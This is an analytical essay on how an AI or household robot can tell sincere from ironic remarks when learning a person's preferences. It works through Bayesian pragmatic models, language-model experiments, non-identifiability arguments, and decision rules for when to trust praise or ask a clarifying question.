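
In the sunny-day example, the same base rate would still give amazing weather a probability of 78 per cent, close to the affect model's 79. So a model can produce sensible answers without representing feelings, as long as it has a realistic estimate of how often people are ironic.

### Which model fits people better?

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared the two approaches on the weather data and on the earlier data about prices. The table gives the average difference between each model's probabilities and people's, so lower is better.

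| Model | Weather | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Affect model, pragmatic listener | 0.1278 | 0.0436 |
| (RSA)², literal listener | 0.1647 | 0.0438 |
| (RSA)², pragmatic listener | 0.1229 | 0.0467 |

The pragmatic listener in (RSA)² does slightly better than the affect model on the weather and slightly worse on prices. On prices, the first layer of (RSA)² does better than the full model, so reasoning about the speaker didn't help there.

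Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues blame the price result on giving each of the four strategies for numbers a probability of one quarter for every remark. "The kettle costs 51 dollars" is nearly always literal, but their model listener assigns a one-in-four chance to understatement and spreads that quarter over prices of $500 and above. The explanation is plausible, and it shows how much the model depends on the probabilities of its strategies.

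For the weather data, the researchers took these probabilities from people's irony ratings of the same photographs and remarks. They trained a small neural network to produce the strategy functions, using 60 per cent of the data on how people had interpreted the remarks. The affect model had to infer irony without the ratings, using three fitted parameters. Under those conditions, (RSA)²'s advantage of 0.0049 is weak evidence that it explains irony better.

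The affect model in this comparison was also a reconstruction. In its printed equations, feelings depend on the photograph and not on the state of the weather, so the word "terrible" could not convey any feeling. This may be a notation error, since Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked by eye that their version reproduced the original predictions.

They also prove that (RSA)² can reproduce the affect model. For each goal, such as conveying arousal, a designer can write a strategy function that gives the same results. The reverse isn't true, because a strategy function can produce patterns of belief that no choice of goals can. (RSA)² is therefore more flexible, but it also rules out fewer patterns. The proof doesn't show that feelings are unnecessary, because a strategy function that reproduces the affect model would have to contain the same information about people's feelings.

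### Handing the judgments to a language model

A designer can't collect human ratings for every remark a robot might hear, so Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tried to get the numbers from language models. They built a set of short scenes called PragMega+ by taking 25 ironic scenes from an existing collection, writing 25 more, and then changing the facts of all 50 to make sincere versions.

In one pair, Bruce comes home and tells his children, "I love how clean your room is." The children have left the room dirty in the ironic version and cleaned it in the sincere one. Two of the possible meanings are that Bruce is happy with the room and that he is annoyed about it. The other two, that keeping a room clean is important and that he forgot to make dinner, are distractors.

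The researchers used a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to estimate most of the probabilities, including how likely each meaning was from the scene alone, how likely the speaker was to be sincere, and how likely each meaning was if the speaker was sincere and if not. They left the word "irony" out of the question about sincerity because it made the answers worse. They used a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate 50 other things that each speaker might have said.

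On 25 ironic and 25 sincere test scenes, Mistral's direct answers gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.73. The best version of (RSA)² raised this to 0.85. This version used only the first layer of the model and treated the strategy that Mistral gave the higher probability as certain.

The average combines very different results for the two kinds of scene. For ironic scenes, Mistral's direct answers gave the correct meaning a probability of only 0.48, while every version of (RSA)² gave it more than 0.8. For sincere scenes, the direct answers reached 0.95 and the best version of (RSA)² only 0.77, mainly because Mistral gave too little probability to the literal strategy. That probability averaged just 0.55 when the speaker was sincere, compared with 0.88 for irony when the speaker was ironic.

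Half of the test scenes are ironic, which is far more than a robot should expect at home. The reported averages imply that the best version of (RSA)² scored about 0.93 on ironic scenes. If 8 per cent of remarks were ironic, it would give the correct meaning an average probability of

$$0.92 \times 0.77 + 0.08 \times 0.93 \approx 0.78$$

Mistral's direct answers would average about 0.91. On these figures, (RSA)² is the better choice only when more than about 29 per cent of remarks are ironic. A more accurate judge of sincerity would lower that threshold. Both language models are also small and old by current standards.

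The experiment also gives little support to the idea that listeners succeed by reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. With Mistral's own probabilities for the strategies, the pragmatic listener scored 0.80, against 0.74 for the literal listener it builds on. The pragmatic listener fell to 0.44 when the researchers replaced the prior over meanings (what Mistral expected from the scene before anybody spoke) with a flat one. They conclude that most of its gain came from the prior.

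They trace this to the alternative remarks. Llama mostly wrote plain statements of the ironic speaker's message, such as "Her scores were well below average" for the pupil who did badly in the exam. With many such options, the model's speaker rarely chooses irony, so the listener has less reason to take "really sharp" as a description of a pupil who did badly. The affect model avoided this problem by giving speakers only five words for the weather, but the number of options real speakers have is closer to Llama's fifty.

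### What each model must know in advance

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues are right that the affect model needs new measurements for every subject, but (RSA)² also needs information, some of which is at least as hard to get.

| Information | Affect model | (RSA)² |
|---|---|---|
| Possible meanings and remarks | Needed | Needed |
| How likely each meaning is in the scene | Needed | Needed |
| How people feel about each state of affairs | Needed | Not needed |
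| How often speakers have each goal | Needed | Not needed |
| How each strategy changes the meaning of words | Not needed | Needed |
| How likely the remark is to be ironic | Inferred | Needed |

The list of meanings and remarks is a problem for both models. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, note that researchers usually write such lists by hand, which ties each model to its own experiment. They built three models in which a language model proposes the alternatives and judges them, for example by deciding whether a description is true or how typical an expression is. The proposals suited the task well, but the judgments were better when they called for intuition than when they relied on concepts from linguistic theory. None of the three models was about irony, but Mistral's trouble with sincerity is a similar case of a language model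 being weaker at judging.

(RSA)² leaves out feelings, but it can still recover a preference when the meaning is itself an evaluation, such as "the job was terrible". How strong an evaluation it recovers depends entirely on what the designer counts as the opposite of the words, and people disagree about that.

In *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019), crowd workers rewrote ironic messages to say what the speakers had meant, and a linguist assigned 500 of the rewrites to one or more categories. About 42 per cent replaced a word with its antonym, 28 per cent used simple negation and 23 per cent weakened the sentiment. Applied to "Great job", these methods could produce "terrible job", "not a great job" or something milder still. On the scale where a broken cup is worth −10, "terrible job" might mean −10, while "not a great job" could mean anything below about +5. Only 2.8 per cent of the rewrites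 expressed a wish, the form from which a robot could most directly learn what the speaker had wanted instead.

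## Can words alone show whether a stated preference is sincere?

Words alone can't show whether a stated preference is sincere, because "I love having the window open" could come from someone who loves it or from someone who hates it and is being sarcastic. In Kao and Goodman's weather study, the listener also has context. Ann and her friend are looking at the same sky, and most people feel the same way about a sunny day, so the friend can guess Ann's opinion before she speaks. A preference learner often can't make such a guess, because the speaker's opinion is what it is trying to learn.

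Participants in that study seem to have relied heavily on the shared view of the weather. Kao and Goodman could explain 91 per cent of the variation in irony ratings using whether the weather looked good or bad, whether Ann's word was positive or negative, and how the two combined. But someone with unusual tastes in weather would produce the same mismatch between word and weather while speaking sincerely.

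### A listener with no expectations

Suppose Ann says, "The weather is terrible," to a friend on the phone in another city who has no idea what the weather is like. We can model this by giving the three opinions of the weather in the sunny-day example equal priors and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

| Ann's opinion of the weather | Probability of "terrible" | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, sunny-day priors |
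|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.655 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| OK | 0.152 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Amazing | 0.193 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

The friend on the phone now takes the remark literally with a probability of about 66 per cent and ironically with about 19 per cent. The probability that Ann is pleased falls from 75 to 23 per cent. Both listeners have the same beliefs about how people talk, including how often people just want to show strong feeling. They differ only in what they expected Ann to think.

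Someone who thinks the weather is terrible is about 3.4 times as likely to call it "terrible" as someone who thinks it is amazing. The word is therefore always evidence for the literal reading, and the model infers irony only if its prior makes the opposite opinion more than about 3.4 times as likely as the literal one. A new household robot that doesn't know what music its owner likes would probably take a sarcastic "Amazing playlist" as praise.

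### A speaker who really dislikes sunshine

Now suppose the friend is back at the window on a sunny day, but bright light gives Ann migraines. She says "The weather is terrible" and means it. With the original priors, the listener gives the sincere reading a probability of only about 7 per cent and concludes that Ann is probably delighted. If Ann had loved the sunshine and called the weather "amazing", the listener would have given the sincere reading a probability of 94 per cent.

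The 7 per cent is correct if the priors are accurate. In that case, 20 people in every 1,000 find sunny weather terrible, and about 13 of them say so. Another 27 people say "terrible" but think the weather is ok, and 155 say it but think the weather is amazing. So 13 of the 195 people who say "terrible" are sincere, or 7 per cent. A listener that always chooses the most likely reading will be right about the 155 but wrong about all 13 sincere speakers.

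The model therefore tends to replace unusual preferences with typical ones. This is reasonable for following a conversation about the weather, where a misunderstanding does little harm, but it is worse for learning preferences. A robot could assume typical tastes without listening to anybody, so it needs to listen mainly in case its owner's tastes are different.

The result also depends on how rare the unusual preference is, which is hard to measure. Kao and Goodman asked 49 people to rate each view on a five-point scale, then added one to every count so that no rating had a probability of zero. A rating that nobody chose would still get a probability of 1/54, or just under 2 per cent, whether the true share was 2 per cent or one in a million. If only 1 person in 500 finds sunny weather terrible, and the rest of the original 2 per cent find it amazing instead, the probability that Ann means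 what she says drops to 0.7 per cent.

According to the model, Ann could make her dislike of sunshine more believable by repeating it. If she calls the weather "terrible" on four sunny days, the probability that she means it rises to 75 per cent. This assumes that she decides afresh each day what she wants to convey. If someone who loves sunshine made the same joke four days in a row, the listener would wrongly come to believe that they hate it.

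### Many explanations for the same words

The same problem arises with a whole population. Suppose that everybody in a large company either loves or hates the new coffee, and that 20 per cent say they love it while the rest say they hate it. Write *q* for the share who really love it and *i* for the share of remarks that are ironic, and assume that lovers and haters are ironic equally often. The people who say "I love it" are sincere lovers and ironic haters, so

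$$q(1-i) + (1-q)\,i = 0.2$$

There is one equation and two unknowns, and many pairs of numbers fit it.

| Ironic remarks | People who love the coffee |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% |

The words rule out an irony rate between 20 and 80 per cent, because that would require a negative number of staff, or more than all of them, to love the coffee. Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of the 20 per cent who say they love it, but doesn't show whether a fifth of the staff love it or nobody does.

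Hearing from each person many times is more useful. If 20 per cent love the coffee and nobody is ironic, a fifth of the staff will say "I love it" every time and the rest never will. If nobody loves it and each remark has a 20 per cent chance of being ironic, everyone will say it in about two of every ten remarks. A learner could easily tell these patterns apart. But if a fifth of the staff hate the coffee and are sarcastic about it every time, they will sound exactly like sincere coffee lovers.

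No amount of listening can remove that last ambiguity. A sincere speaker with the preference *w* and a consistently ironic speaker with the opposite preference, −*w*, have the same probability of saying any sequence of words. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes's rule, and after *n* remarks the learner is left with

$$\frac{P(w,\ \text{sincere} \mid u_1,\dots,u_n)}{P(-w,\ \text{ironic} \mid u_1,\dots,u_n)} = \frac{P(w)\,P(\text{sincere})}{P(-w)\,P(\text{ironic})}$$

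The right-hand side does not depend on the remarks, so the learner's relative confidence in the two explanations is the same after a thousand remarks as before the first.

The equation also implies that a learner judging a single remark will treat it as sincere only if the stated preference is more common than irony. If a share *q* of people hold the stated preference and everybody else holds the opposite one, the learner compares *q*(1 − *i*) for the sincere reading with (1 − *q*)*i* for the ironic one. The ironic reading is more likely exactly when *q* is smaller than *i*, and the learner then infers the opposite preference.

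With the 8 per cent from Gibbs's recordings of friends, that means any taste shared by fewer than 8 per cent of people. The threshold could be higher online. *Can Cognitive Scientists Help Computers Recognize Irony?* (Wallace and Kertz, 2014) gives a preliminary estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of Reddit comments contain irony. Both figures include hyperbole, so the true threshold must be lower. But many real preferences are held by fewer than one person in twenty. The calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about arousal or speakers' goals, so the bias towards typical preferences isn't limited to the weather model.

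### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, which is a more general form of this ambiguity. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which is whatever process turns the person's wants into actions. The learner's only data is the behaviour, *p*(*R*). In their proof, this data already covers what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

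Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. They then describe three absurd explanations that would fit anybody's behaviour:

- The person wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way.
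- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do in each situation.
- The person's only wish is to avoid doing what they do, and they always choose whatever they want least.

All three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. A program containing a full explanation of somebody's behaviour can generate that behaviour with little extra code, so the shortest program that generates the behaviour can't be much longer than the explanation. Each absurd explanation needs only that shortest program and a few more lines.

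A reversed version of the true explanation is also nearly as short as the true one. Write −*R* for a person who hates everything that *R* values, and −*p* for a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it must record in detail how people fall short of their own goals. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay, and apparently do so more for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is less convincing than the rest of their argument, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the real wants and biases behind it could still be the shortest way to generate it.

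A preference for simpler descriptions would do little to separate sincerity from irony. Describing an ironic speaker takes perhaps one more "not" than describing a sincere one. A learner could use that small difference to favour sincerity, but it would do so equally for everyone, however sarcastic they were. The difference also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, since in some languages the ironic speaker's description is shorter.

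### How far the parallel holds

If the learner has only words to go on, a speaker who is always ironic is an exact case of the reversed pair, where −*R* is the speaker's preferences and −*p* is the habit of saying the opposite.

The parallel no longer holds once the learner can also watch what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed person acts against their own wishes in everything, but someone who sarcastically says "I love this coffee" still leaves it in the cup, while a sincere speaker drinks it. So a learner can usually separate irony from sincerity if it assumes that people tend to choose what they like. This is a much weaker assumption than that people mean whatever they say.

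The ambiguity about speech is harder to dismiss than the ambiguity about choices. Nobody always chooses what they want least, so a designer can ignore that possibility without much worry. But sarcastic people are common, and a designer who ignores them will misread real users. Few people are sarcastic every time, though, and the symmetry between sincere and sarcastic speech is exact only for those who are, at least on the subject in question.

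### Can shared conventions fill the gap?

Philosophers of language knew about a similar problem long before anyone tried to build a preference learner. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, explains that Donald Davidson credited W. V. Quine with the insight that evidence from speech is always "a vector of meaning and belief". Whether somebody accepts a sentence depends on both what they take it to mean and what they believe, and the listener observes only the combined result. Yet people understand one another well enough, so they must use assumptions that a literal learner lacks.

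Shared conventions may help show whether a stated preference is sincere. In *Truthfulness and Relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) discuss the philosopher David Lewis's example of a population that constantly uses irony and hyperbole. Lewis thought these people are still truthful in their language, though not literally truthful, because figurative meanings depart from literal ones in systematic ways. If so, a robot could learn these departures much as it learns grammar.

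Wilson and Sperber object that nobody has written such rules down, and that figurative meanings depend on a context that listeners build while they interpret the remark. One of their examples is "You're a genius", meaning that somebody is very clever. The same sentence means roughly the reverse when said to a man who has locked himself out. A rule that takes only the words as input can't produce both meanings.

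The form of a sentence doesn't guarantee sincerity either. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green illustrates this point of Davidson's with two people stranded in a wilderness. One spills lighter fluid over the little food they have left, and the other says, "That was brilliant." The sarcastic remark has the grammar of an ordinary statement. A special word for marking sincere remarks wouldn't help for long, because sarcastic people could use it too, as they already do with "honestly" in "I honestly love it."

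Conventions do support the assumption that most assertions aren't ironic. Green argues that the practice of making assertions developed because it reliably passes on information, which it could hardly do if people usually meant the opposite of what they said. A learner can therefore ignore the bottom two rows of the table about coffee, where at least 80 per cent of remarks are ironic. The remarks still don't show whether 20 per cent of the staff love the coffee or none do, or which of them are joking.

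Bennett argues that two listeners who haven't consulted each other will generally adjust to a speaker's oddities in the same way. This suggests that they are following shared rules, whereas Davidson believed that people deal with odd uses of language by improvising, without any rules agreed in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann reason similarly that because people often agree about what others prefer, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

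Listeners can agree on an interpretation and still be wrong. Suppose Ann says the weather is terrible on a sunny day, and she means it because sunshine gives her migraines. Two friends who assume that everybody loves sunshine will both laugh, thinking she is being ironic. A robot trained to match their interpretation would make the same mistake.

### Does context fill it?

A listener can also use what it knows about the situation and the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) gives the example of a speaker who says that Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy. The listener knows that this is false and that the speaker follows politics, so the speaker presumably means the opposite.

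Knowing the facts can help reveal irony when a remark is about a fact. Wallace and Kertz discuss a harder sentence, "Obama is a socialist", which some people sincerely believe and others say to mock those who do. Knowing about Obama's policies won't show whether the speaker is sincere. A system needs to know the speaker's politics, which may be what it was meant to learn from the remark.

A robot can recognise sarcasm about a broken cup because nearly everybody wants their cups intact, but for the same reason it learns little from the remark. People's preferences in music, food and room temperature vary much more, so the robot has more to learn about them and less basis for detecting irony.

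A speaker's other preferences can still help a learner interpret a statement. An owner who complains about heat, keeps the lights low and takes holidays in Norway is more likely than most people to mean it when they call a sunny day terrible. Wallace and Kertz recommend building this kind of information about speakers into irony detectors. But this requires a history for each speaker, which the learner doesn't always have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Sandy Goldberg that readers are entitled to expect less of anonymous claims, such as those in online comment threads, partly because they can't assess who is making them. For the same reason, a learner can't check an anonymous "Best headphones I've ever owned" against anything else the writer likes.

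### What choices add

Observed choices are the best of these sources, because they can distinguish a sincere speaker from a consistently ironic one. Suppose a robot hears Ann call a sunny day terrible and then sees her shut the blinds. Suppose also that people who find sunny weather terrible shut the blinds 80 per cent of the time, people who find it ok 30 per cent, and people who find it amazing 10 per cent.

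| Evidence | Probability that Ann finds sunny weather terrible |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The remark | 7% |
| The remark, and she shuts the blinds once | 31% |
| The remark, and she shuts the blinds on two separate days | 68% |
| She shuts the blinds on two separate days, but says nothing | 35% |

The remark still matters after the robot has seen Ann's choices. Without it, the same two observations would leave the probability at only 35 per cent. The word "terrible" was weak evidence while the robot had strong reasons to expect the opposite, but it is much stronger evidence now that Ann's behaviour has weakened those reasons.

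The calculation still depends on the link between liking something and choosing it. Ann may love the sun but shut the blinds because of the glare on her television. If most people do that, shutting the blinds is weak evidence of anyone's taste in weather.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a single choice fits two opposite preferences. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house, which only one possible pair of cards could beat. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards would probably reveal which it was. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing that conclusion already requires many assumptions about how people's choices reflect their wants.

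A lack of choices to observe will probably be a bigger problem in practice than this sort of ambiguity. A robot can watch whether its owner drinks the coffee, opens the window or shuts the blinds. But if the owner says "I'd love to have my mother-in-law living with us", the robot can't wait until she has moved in to find out whether the owner meant it.

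## Is it safer to assume that people mean what they say?

A robot that must act before it sees what its owner does has to decide how far to trust what the owner says. Milli and Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that if a robot is going to be wrong about how a person communicates, taking the person literally is the safer mistake. But their theorem covers people who are trying to teach the robot, not people who are being ironic.

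### The theorem

Milli and Dragan compare two kinds of people and two kinds of robot. A literal person acts on what they want, and a literal robot assumes that people do this. A pedagogic person chooses actions to teach a literal robot what they want, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people are teaching it.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes they are pedagogic concludes that the grass is forbidden, because they would otherwise have walked on it. A robot that assumes they are literal, and started with even odds, is only 67 per cent sure that the grass is forbidden. Assuming that a literal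 person is pedagogic can therefore make the robot certain of something false. The opposite mistake only leaves it less sure than it could be.

The theorem covers any situation in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, *U*. Write *H*₀ and *H*₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot. Then

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

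The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The literal robot has the best possible strategy for a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot, and this adaptation leaves the pair at least as well off as before.
3. The pedagogic robot has the best possible strategy for a pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with that person.

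It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof holds even if the person teaches clumsily, as long as their teaching doesn't make the literal robot do worse than it would have done without any.

### Evidence from 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so a robot had to choose between eight possible sets of rules. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would study their route and that they would also receive the learner's points.

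As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. According to the theorem, the pedagogic robot should do better with them if it models teachers correctly.

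The pedagogic model described only 70.0 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70 per cent of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

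The same could happen with irony. Kao and Goodman's model matches how listeners interpret ironic remarks about the weather, but nobody has shown that it matches how owners talk to robots.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people does not necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan found that an equal mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at working out the rules.

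They also give a small example in which the model that better predicts what people say is worse at inferring their preferences. Their example uses abstract symbols, but remarks work equally well. Suppose a robot has a record of nine remarks. A pleased owner said "Lovely" twice and "Fine" once. A displeased owner said "Fine" twice and "Awful" four times. Two models of speech agree about pleased owners and disagree about displeased ones.

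| | "Lovely" | "Fine" | "Awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased owner, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Displeased owner, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Displeased owner, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the record exactly, and it gives the nine remarks four times the probability that model B does. The robot, however, needs to infer from each remark whether the owner was pleased. "Lovely" and "Awful" settle this under either model, so only the three uses of "Fine" matter. If the robot starts from even odds, the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answers are

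$$A: \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125 \qquad B: \tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.148$$

So model B gives better inferences. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but the correct value supports their claim.)

Model B scores higher because the robot's prior is wrong. The prior gives even odds that the owner is pleased or displeased, but six of the nine remarks came from a displeased owner. Model B's mistake about how displeased owners talk happens to offset this error. With an accurate prior, model A scores 0.148 and model B only 0.128. A designer who improves a robot's model of sarcasm without checking its prior about what people like could therefore make its inferences worse.

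### Why the theorem doesn't cover irony

Milli and Dragan don't discuss irony, so this is an inference from their proof. The proof holds only if the person's adaptation helps a literal robot, or at least doesn't harm it. An owner who switches from plain criticism to "Great job" is adapting to a listener who will understand the irony. The switch makes things worse with a literal robot, which learns to break cups.

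Write *I* for the ironic owner and *R*<sub>I</sub> for a robot with the best strategy for that owner. Without the broken step, only two separate inequalities remain:

$$U(I, R_I) \ge U(I, R_0) \qquad U(H_0, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_I)$$

These results mean that each robot does best with the kind of speaker it expects. They don't show whether it is worse to take an ironic speaker literally or to hear irony in a sincere one.

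That depends on how likely irony is and how much each mistake costs. Let *i* be the probability that a particular remark is ironic, *c*<sub>L</sub> the cost of taking an ironic remark literally, and *c*<sub>S</sub> the cost of reversing a sincere one. If the robot must do one or the other, it should trust the words when

$$i\,c_L < (1-i)\,c_S$$

| Probability of irony | Reversing the remark is safer if a literal mistake costs more than |
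|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as much as the opposite mistake |
| 8% | 11.5 times as much |
| 30% | 2.3 times as much |
| 50% | the same |
| 80% | a quarter as much |

If the robot misreads "Amazing playlist", the owner either hears more music they dislike or loses music they enjoy. These mistakes are about equally bad, so the robot should trust the words unless irony is more likely than not. But suppose the owner says of a box of family photographs, "Oh, throw them all out." Obeying a joke would lose the photographs permanently, while ignoring a sincere request would leave the box taking up space for another day. Even a 1 per cent chance of irony might be enough reason not to obey.

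The relevant probability is the one for this remark in this situation, not the owner's overall average.

The theorem can apply again if the owner notices the robot's mistake and starts speaking plainly, because the owner is then adapting helpfully to the literal robot. This is more likely if the robot shows what it has understood. The owner can't adapt this way if the robot is learning from old recordings or from a joke the owner made to a housemate.

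Some exaggeration fits the theorem too. If an owner has learned that the robot ignores mild requests, saying "I'm dying for a coffee" may be a sensible way to get one, and the exaggeration helps a literal robot serve them. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an owner who exaggerates for fun, without thinking about how the robot will respond.

### What pragmatic learners assume about speakers

Researchers have built learners that reason about why a speaker chose certain words, but most of these learners still expect a helpful speaker. The flight-booking model of Lin and colleagues is an example. It gives the probability that a customer with preferences *θ*, facing a set of flights *M*, will say *u* as

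$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The action part assumes the customer chooses words to get the right flight booked now. The reward part assumes the words describe what the customer likes in general. The researchers set α to 0.5, giving the two parts equal weight.

The model chose the customer's best flight 59.1 per cent of the time on new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Using only the action part, it was right 52.8 per cent of the time, and using only the reward part, 57.8 per cent. Two versions that inferred preferences directly from the words, without modelling how speakers choose among possible remarks, reached about 53 per cent.

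Reasoning about speakers therefore helps, but these speakers were unusually cooperative. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, in which the players had understood each other best. If a customer says sarcastically, "Oh, I just love a third stopover", the action part of the model wrongly favours the flight with the most stops, and the reward part makes the same mistake by inferring that the customer likes stopovers.

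Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, returned to the mushroom pickers and assumed that a guide wants the listener to collect good mushrooms. The guide may be thinking only about the patch in front of them or about later ones too. If the listener will visit *H* patches, the value of an utterance is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

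When *H* is 1, the guide should give an instruction such as "take the spotted red one". When *H* is larger, a description such as "spotted is +1" is usually more useful.

The model predicts that a guide who cares about results and not truth will exaggerate. Saying "spotted is +2" when the true value is +1 makes the listener choose spotted mushrooms more reliably. But the 99 participants, who chose 2,772 messages from menus, almost always picked true descriptions.

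A pragmatic listener that inferred the guide's horizon and preferences together scored an average of 0.94 on future mushrooms, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Nearly all the improvement came from instructions, where it scored 0.42 higher. Taking people at their word worked slightly better for descriptions, which state directly what things are worth. The pragmatic listener scored 0.07 lower on these because it treated true statements as possible exaggerations. The menus left almost no room for sarcasm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same would hold in conversation.

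Some researchers argue that literal learning has dangers of its own. In the example that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either two more blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top in either order. If the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot's belief in the two-at-the-side shape rises from *b* to at most

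$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.2, the new belief is one third, so the robot builds the other shape, and the person can't prevent this on that turn. A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted the other shape would have placed the top block first to avoid confusion, so it becomes certain that the person wants both blocks at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are more responsive to people's cues whether or not the robots' model of people is accurate. That seems right, but a more responsive robot also responds to cues that nobody intended. With *b* at 0.2, the literal robot finishes the right shape 80 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot always succeeds with people who are signalling, but only 60 per cent of the time with people who place a block wherever it fits. The pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people are signalling.

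### Believing praise without fully trusting it

A robot can treat a remark as evidence that is usually, but not always, reliable, so it doesn't have to choose between trusting the remark and assuming it means the opposite.

Suppose an owner praises 60 per cent of the outcomes they like and 5 per cent of the outcomes they dislike. Praise is then 12 times as likely after a good outcome as after a bad one. If the robot thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the owner liked what it did, then after "Great job" the probability is

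$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57$$

| Probability that the owner liked it, before the praise | After the praise, literal listener | After the praise, hedged listener |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 100% | 57% |
| 1% | 100% | 11% |

The hedged listener learns nearly as much as the literal one from praise for ordinary work. It stays uncertain about praise for a broken cup, without having to classify the remark as sarcastic or sincere.

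Work on learning from people's choices also supports some caution. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Skalse and Abate found that a learner that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any error in that assumption, while one that allows for noisy choices can tolerate a fairly wide range of errors.

A hedged listener can still be misled by a repeated joke, as Ann's listener could be, if it treats each remark as independent evidence. For example, it might again start with a 10 per cent probability that the owner likes an outcome, then hear "Great job" after that outcome on three occasions. If it applies the 5 per cent chance of insincere praise independently each time, its estimate rises to 99.5 per cent.

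But the 5 per cent could be an average over different people. Perhaps nine owners in ten never praise what they dislike, and the tenth does so half the time. One "Great job" still raises the probability to 57 per cent, but three raise it only to 66 per cent, because a sarcastic owner would probably repeat the joke. The robot should therefore estimate how sarcastic this owner is as well as what they like. Sumers and colleagues' mushroom listener did something similar by inferring each guide's horizon instead of assuming it.

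Even when the owner probably liked an outcome, the robot shouldn't always repeat it. Suppose that repeating a liked outcome is worth 2 to the owner, repeating a disliked one is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the probability that the owner liked the outcome is 57 per cent, repeating it has an expected value of about −3.1, so the robot should do nothing. At 92 per cent, the expected value is about +1.1. The break-even point is 83 per cent.

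### When a question is worth asking

The robot could also just ask "Did you actually like that?" Questions take up the owner's time, and a robot that queried every compliment would soon be unbearable. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for language-model assistants: ask when

$$\text{expected value after the answer} - \text{value of acting now} > \text{cost of asking}$$

If there is a 57 per cent chance that the owner liked the outcome, the robot will do nothing unless it can ask, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks and always gets a true answer, it will repeat the outcome in the 57 per cent of cases where the owner liked it, for an expected value of 0.57 × 2, or about 1.1. Asking is worthwhile if the burden on the owner is less than that value. At 92 per cent, the robot would repeat the outcome without asking, so a question would remove an 8 per cent chance of losing 10, which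 is worth about 0.8.

The robot gains most from asking at the break-even point of 83 per cent, although it is most uncertain at 50 per cent. A robot that asks whenever it is unsure will therefore ask some of the less useful questions.

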